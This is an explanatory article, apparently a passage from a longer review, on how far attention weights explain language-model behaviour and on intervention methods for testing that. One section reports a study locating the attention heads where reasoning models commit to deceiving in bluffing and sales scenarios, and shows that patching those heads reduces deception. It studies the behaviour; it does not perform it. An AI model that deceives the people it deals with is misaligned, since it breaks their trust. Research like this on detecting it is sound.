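| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| The researchers' own method | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods gave more than 94% of their total score to distractors. The paper's new method, which learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely, still gave them about 85%. The distractors that tended to score highly included common function words and punctuation. Adding up the scores for each part of the prompt would therefore be badly misleading.

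However, the ratios rose with length for all six methods, so none got worse at telling the two kinds of token apart. The shares fell because there were far more distractors, each with a small score, much as softmax spreads attention in a long prompt. Some of those small scores may be correct, since irrelevant text can slightly affect a model's confidence.

A second experiment also suggests that the rankings are more useful than the shares. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts for Qwen3-14B. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% when gradient size was used to score the tokens, 81.2% when AT2 was used, and 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores. With 95% removed, accuracy fell to 10.1%, 36.2% and 0%, respectively.

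The two gradient methods had the lowest ratios in the password test. A poor match with gradients, as in the 2019 experiments, is therefore weak evidence by itself against attention, at least if gradients were similarly unreliable in those small classifiers. Jain and Wallace had warned that gradients aren't a ground truth. The password test doesn't show that raw attention is better, because raw attention wasn't tested. AtMan and AT2 both use attention, but AtMan changes it to see how the output changes, and AT2 learns to convert it into a measure of influence.

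### Where the question stands for language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the original debate concerned encoder models that classify text. The results don't transfer directly to language models that generate text. The small classifiers made each prediction from one weighted average, whereas a language model combines the outputs of hundreds of heads, so a single head's weights explain even less of the model's output.

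People still offer attention as an explanation, and sometimes they test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the sentences that receive the most attention as reasons. It then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This tests whether the sentences affect the prediction, although other sentences with the same information could hide the effect, as redundancy could for Serrano and Smith. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that combining attention with gradients generally works better than attention alone.

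Kadem and Zheng take a middle position, concluding that attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses but that only an intervention can show which patterns affect what a model does. For example, if a role prompt makes a head attend more to the word "doctor", the weights show that the head's routing changed. To claim that this altered the answer, a researcher would have to undo the change and see whether the original answer returns.

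## How can a reading of attention be tested?

Researchers test a reading of attention by intervening inside the model. They can block attention to part of the prompt, strengthen it, remove a head, or copy a head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Each intervention tests something different, and each can give misleading results.

### Blocking attention to a span

Suppose we think the final token gets its answer from a particular sentence. To block that route, we set the final token's scores for the sentence to minus infinity before the softmax, as causal masking does for later tokens. The sentence's weights become zero and the others grow so that the total is still 1. If the sentence had attention mass $m$, the head's output changes from $r$ to

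$$r' = \frac{r - m\,r_S}{1-m}$$

where $r_S$ is the average of the sentence's value vectors, weighted by the attention within it. Blocking therefore removes one contribution and enlarges all the others. If $m$ is 0.8, every other token's weight becomes five times as large, and that alone could disturb the answer. It helps to block a control span too, ideally one with a similar attention mass and not just the same number of tokens.

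If the answer changes much more than in the control, the model probably used the direct route from the sentence to the final token. If it doesn't change, the sentence may still matter, because other tokens may have picked up its information earlier. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does not measure this indirect effect when it blocks a span, but notes that the span also shapes the keys and values of later tokens.

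Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) show in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* how much information can travel this way. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, the same picture and question in two orders. On one benchmark, it scored 0.351 with the question last and 0.270 with the question first. Then, on 250 yes-or-no items, they blocked attention from the position that produces the answer in all 36 layers.

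| Blocked span | Change in accuracy, question first | Change in accuracy, question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text of the same size | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

When the question came last, blocking the image didn't reduce accuracy, even though the questions are about the image. The question's tokens come after the image, so they can attend to it and pass on information from it. Likewise, blocking the question had no effect when it came first, but this doesn't show that the answer is independent of the question, because the image tokens have already attended to it. Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge that information can reach the answer this way. Their other evidence is that repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy.

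The result of a blocking test also depends on which layers are blocked. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines phrases that make a model change language. Hiding the phrase from the late layers had no effect, because the information was already in the final token's residual stream by then. The signal weakened only gradually as the researchers extended the block back to layer 17. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) likewise notes that, in its own blocking experiments, information may have crossed between two positions in an earlier layer.

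### Adding a bias to the scores

A gentler test adds a number $b$ to the scores of a span before the softmax, as Xiang did for whole prompts. If the span had attention mass $m$, it now has

$$m' = \frac{m e^b}{1-m+m e^b}$$

With $b = 1$, a mass of 0.10 rises to 0.23, while a mass of 0.90 rises only to 0.96, so the same bias can change one head much more than another. A negative bias reduces attention without blocking it. Trying several values of $b$ shows whether the answer changes steadily with attention, which is better evidence than one large change.

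As with the boosts used against persona drift, a bias can help even if a lack of attention didn't cause the problem. A strong bias can also do damage, and *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) caps it because too much focus on the instruction makes the output worse. If the output doesn't change, the first thing to check is whether attention moved in the heads and at the distances that matter.

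Restoring attention to its earlier level may not restore its effect. Xiang tuned a bias for each head to stop attention to the prompt from fading as the text got longer. In fully trained models, the prompt's influence then grew instead of staying level. Xiang takes this as a sign that attention isn't the same as the information carried, although the tuning also failed to settle in those models.

### Removing a head

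Removing a head tests whether the model depends on what the head writes to the residual stream. One way is to set the head's output to zero, which also removes any constant part that later layers depend on. Another is to replace the output with an average, which keeps the constant part but can also retain useful information. For example, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages a head's output over all the positions in the same prompt, so anything those positions share remains.

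*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the head's weights with uniform attention instead. This would hardly change a head that was already diffuse, but a head that was attending mostly to a sink would start averaging irrelevant text. In Oskin's experiment, something similar did more harm than switching the head off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the usual replacements for a head's output (zero, an average, or an output from another prompt) are different doses of the head's signal, and that the dose from zero or an average varies from prompt to prompt.

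A small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that the head was unimportant, because other parts of the model can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In the smallest GPT-2, three heads do most of the copying of a name into the answer, and eight known backup heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backups by removing heads one at a time, which gave an AUROC of only 0.60. The AUROC was 0.94 when it instead measured how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were removed.

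Removing a head is also an imprecise test of its attention, because it eliminates everything the head does, including functions unrelated to the difference between the prompts.

### Copying from one prompt into another

Copying is closer to the question we usually want to ask. Take two prompts, A and B, with the same number of tokens. In prompt A, a head's output at the final token is $\sum_j a_j^A v_j^A$. We can replace it with either

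$$\sum_j a_j^B v_j^A \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_j a_j^B v_j^B$$

Copying only a head's attention pattern from one prompt to another tests whether reading from different places would change the answer. Copying the head's whole output also carries over any change in what those places contain. A pattern can be copied only if the two prompts' tokens line up one by one, but an output can be copied between prompts of different lengths, as long as their final tokens play the same role.

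If copying B's output into A produces B's answer, that output is enough to change the answer in this setting. Attention may not be responsible, though, since an earlier layer may have changed the value vectors. Copying only the attention pattern avoids this problem, but it may pair weights with values that the model never combines in normal use.

Testing in both directions is useful because blocking an attention route and restoring the information it carries can give very different results. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares multiple-choice prompts that put the context before the options with prompts that put it after them. With the context first, blocking attention from the options to the context lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8%. Copying the options' internal states from these prompts into the prompts with the context last raised accuracy by only 6.0%. The copied states contain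 something useful, but they don't account for the whole advantage of putting the context first.

### The tests applied to one difference

In an invented example, a model reads notes about 200 patients who need urgent care and says whether each patient needs it. One prompt begins "You are an emergency doctor" and a neutral control of the same length begins "You are a weekend gardener". In one head, the final token's attention mass on the blood test is 0.45 with the doctor prompt and 0.20 with the gardener prompt. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" averages 2.0 with the doctor prompt and 1.0 with the gardener prompt, so changing the role from gardener to doctor raises this difference by 1.0.

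The tempting reading is that the role makes the model pay more attention to the blood test, and that this changes its answer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Block the final token's attention to the blood test in all heads, for both prompts | Doctor 2.0 → 1.2, gardener 1.0 → 0.8 |
| Add a bias of 1.19 in the one head, raising its mass from 0.20 to 0.45 | Gardener 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Replace the head's output in both prompts with the average of the two | Role effect 1.0 → 0.7 |
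| Copy the head's pattern from doctor to gardener | Gardener 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Copy the head's whole output from doctor to gardener | Gardener 1.0 → 1.3 |

Blocking the direct route from the blood test shrinks the role effect from 1.0 to 0.4, so that route seems to matter, provided that blocking a control span has a much smaller effect. The head accounts for about 0.3 of the role effect, whether measured by removing the head or by copying its output. Moving only its attention produces an effect of 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when the value vectors change too, perhaps because the doctor prompt led earlier layers to mark the result as dangerous.

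The attention difference therefore affects the answer, but by itself it explains only about a tenth of the role effect. Another test would be to put the gardener prompt's attention pattern into the doctor prompt. If the doctor's score fell by much more than 0.1, the pattern would matter more in combination with the values that the doctor prompt produces.

### More attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya used a bias to test whether function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, relay information between distant tokens. On average, a token gave 92% less attention to a word 80 tokens back than to one 5 tokens back in GPT-2, 90% less in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% less in OPT-1.3B. If these function words and punctuation marks carry information across that distance, extra attention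 to them might help the model keep track of context.

They increased the scores of these tokens by up to 2 in every head and layer. At the largest increase, attention to function-word positions five tokens back rose by 16% to 24%.

| Model | Runs | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 points |
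| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens, loss of 0.3 at 40–90, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does without controlling it. They suggest that function words help through the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. Another of their experiments fits this. Adding commas between content words lowered GPT-2's probability for a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while adding random content words lowered it by 0.029. But they also inserted the random words at random positions, so position could explain some of the difference.

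The results of the bias are weaker evidence than they look. The only distance at which Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved was 5 tokens, whereas many of the null results are at 40 to 90, and they list this as a limitation. The evidence of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from two runs, and the largest loss came from the weakest bias (0.1), which we would not expect if extra attention caused the harm.

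The shift is also puzzlingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's part of the softmax sum by 7.4. In a single head, this would raise attention to function words by as little as 20% only if they already had about 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, is the same as its average for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have averaged over all of those tokens.

It is also unclear what the effects in the table measure. The paper calls them behavioural but expresses them as changes in "degradation", which it defines only as the fall in attention with distance. If that is the measure here too, the experiment gives little evidence about the models' predictions.

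The retrieval test does measure predictions. Each text contained four facts about people with made-up names, separated by filler. The model had to rank the right name above the other three, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the fact 10 tokens back, LLaMA-3.2-1B succeeded in 35.5% of trials and OPT-1.3B in 36.0%. At 80 tokens, they reached 58.5% and 84.0%. GPT-2 stayed below 25% throughout, so its results are not very informative.

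OPT's attention fades less than the other model's and OPT retrieves better, which is what fading attention would predict, although the paper presents this result as the opposite. Both models retrieved better at greater distances even though their attention fell. That is stronger evidence against a simple link between attention and retrieval, but greater distance also meant wider gaps between the facts. The study gives good reasons not to treat average attention as a measure of importance, but it doesn't show that attention has no effect on retrieval.

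### Five messages to a stuck model

In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico changed the text and compared the model's attention with its behaviour. They set 50 tasks for Qwen3.5-4B, with a tool that always failed. After the model had failed several times, they inserted one of five messages, or none, and recorded how often it gave up. Technical messages suggested a possible cause and another approach. Supportive ones told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop.

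| Message | Words | Attention mass | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Supportive, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Supportive, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 8% |

The messages that drew the most and the least attention both left the abandonment rate at 8%, the same as with no message, so more attention didn't reliably mean either more influence or less. Perhaps the most useful comparison is between the two readable supportive messages, which received similar attention. The model gave up more than twice as often after the first-person one.

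Santana and Vico attribute the order of attention to how surprising the words were. Length could also explain it, since attention to the four readable messages rises exactly with their word counts. Only the scrambled message clearly needs an explanation other than length, because it has the same words as one of the others.

The attention figures come from only one layer. Of the model's 32 layers, 24 use linear attention and have no comparable weights. The researchers also changed the messages without directly changing the attention. Blocking attention to the first-person supportive message would show whether the message's effect depended on that attention.

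### Attention at the right moment

Other experiments found that attention did point to something the model needed. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked image-reading models to name a fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated maths problem. Attention to the picture peaked when the models were about to name the fruit. Blocking this attention at that moment lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy at naming the fruit from 64.9% to 33.4%. When the researchers also stopped every token after the picture from attending to it, accuracy fell to 15.0%. The same complete block during the earlier words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy.

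The remaining 15.0% seems to be mostly guessing. With the complete block in place, the model answered "banana" for 62% of the pictures, although only 8% showed bananas. Two thirds of its correct answers were apples or bananas.

Attention to the instruction rose when the models moved from the fruit to the maths. Blocking that attention at that point lowered the 7B model's rate of answering the maths questions from 83.9% to 0.2%. This is strong evidence that the timing of attention was informative.

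Gupta and colleagues' control for the first token is harder to interpret. The first token received a lot of attention, but blocking it did not reduce accuracy. In the arithmetic experiment by Mamidanna and colleagues, removing the first token ruined performance. The difference may come from the method. Gupta and colleagues describe setting weights to zero after the softmax. If the other weights then stay the same, losing the first token's short value vector has little effect, whereas blocking before the softmax would increase every other token's contribution.

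They also tried boosting attention on a task in which a picture and its caption disagree about where something is. When they boosted attention to whichever of the two the model was about to describe, fully correct answers rose from 21.3% to 49.8% in the same model. Boosting attention to the picture throughout the answer lowered them to 8.6%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that help models follow instructions by boosting attention to them. So a null result from a bias applied everywhere, like the one for function words, doesn't rule out a benefit from a better-targeted one.

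### Heads involved in deception

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the point at which a reasoning model commits to deceiving someone. They tested four models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as a card game with bluffing and a used-car sale. After a given sentence of the model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They treated a sentence as a commitment to deceive if it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

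They then trained classifiers to recognize these sentences in four of the situations and tested them in the fifth. Classifiers that used where the latest token attended, such as the current sentence or earlier text, did better (AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72) than those that used how concentrated its attention was (0.57 to 0.64). Classifiers that used the words themselves did little better than guessing (0.47 to 0.54).

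To find heads that affect the deception, they instead estimated how much copying each head's output from an honest continuation would reduce the probability of the deceptive sentence. They chose the heads using the card game and tested them in the other situations. The table gives the average reduction in the probability of each token in the deceptive sentence.

| Model | Heads chosen | Chosen heads | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Chosen heads, unrelated deceptive text |
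|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 52.8% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 48.2% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 30.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 128 | 77.3% | 28.8% | 31.4% | 69.1% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. The last column shows whether the effect requires honest information or whether output from any other source would also produce it. In gpt-oss-20b, outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences worked almost as well as those from the honest source, so most of the effect probably comes from disrupting the heads. In the two Qwen models, the honest source made a much larger difference.

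These figures cover only one exact sentence, and a model could still deceive in other words. So Merrill and Srivastava also nudged the chosen heads of the smaller Qwen model towards honesty while it wrote. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

The study shows that attention helps predict the commitment and that a small set of heads affects it. The researchers didn't use differences in attention to choose those heads. Copying only those heads' attention patterns would test whether the two findings are connected.

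### Why a head attends where it does

None of these interventions explains why a head gave a token a high score. Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's.

First, they train a separate network to describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of recognizable features plus a remainder. If feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ at the final token and feature $b$ has strength $g_b$ at position $j$, the score is

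$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K u_b + \text{terms with the remainders}$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. (This leaves out normalization and position encoding.) Each term is the contribution of one pair, and sorting the terms by size gives a list of candidate reasons for the score.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowered it, while the second group showed the reverse. The researchers then weakened "yellow" and added "red" only in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted in both groups as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".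 This result is much stronger evidence than the list of pairs alone.

In another prompt, the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Removing a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys made the model suggest generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to remove the feature in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, and they suspect that when they changed fewer heads, others compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change less than half as many.

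The method could also show how a role prompt changes a score. If the query changes from $q$ to $q'$ and the key from $k$ to $k'$, then

$$q' \cdot k' - q \cdot k = (q'-q)\cdot k + q\cdot(k'-k) + (q'-q)\cdot(k'-k)$$

The first term comes from the query, the second from the key, and the third from both changing together. Anyone with an open model can calculate these three numbers. The features are needed only to identify what changed within the query or the key.

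However, the method explains scores, not attention weights. A token's weight can rise because other tokens' scores fell, even if its own score stayed the same, so those other scores need examining too. Kamath and colleagues still do this by hand. Some explanations also involve the remainder, which has no readable meaning. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the remainder hid much of how the model worked out which answer was correct.
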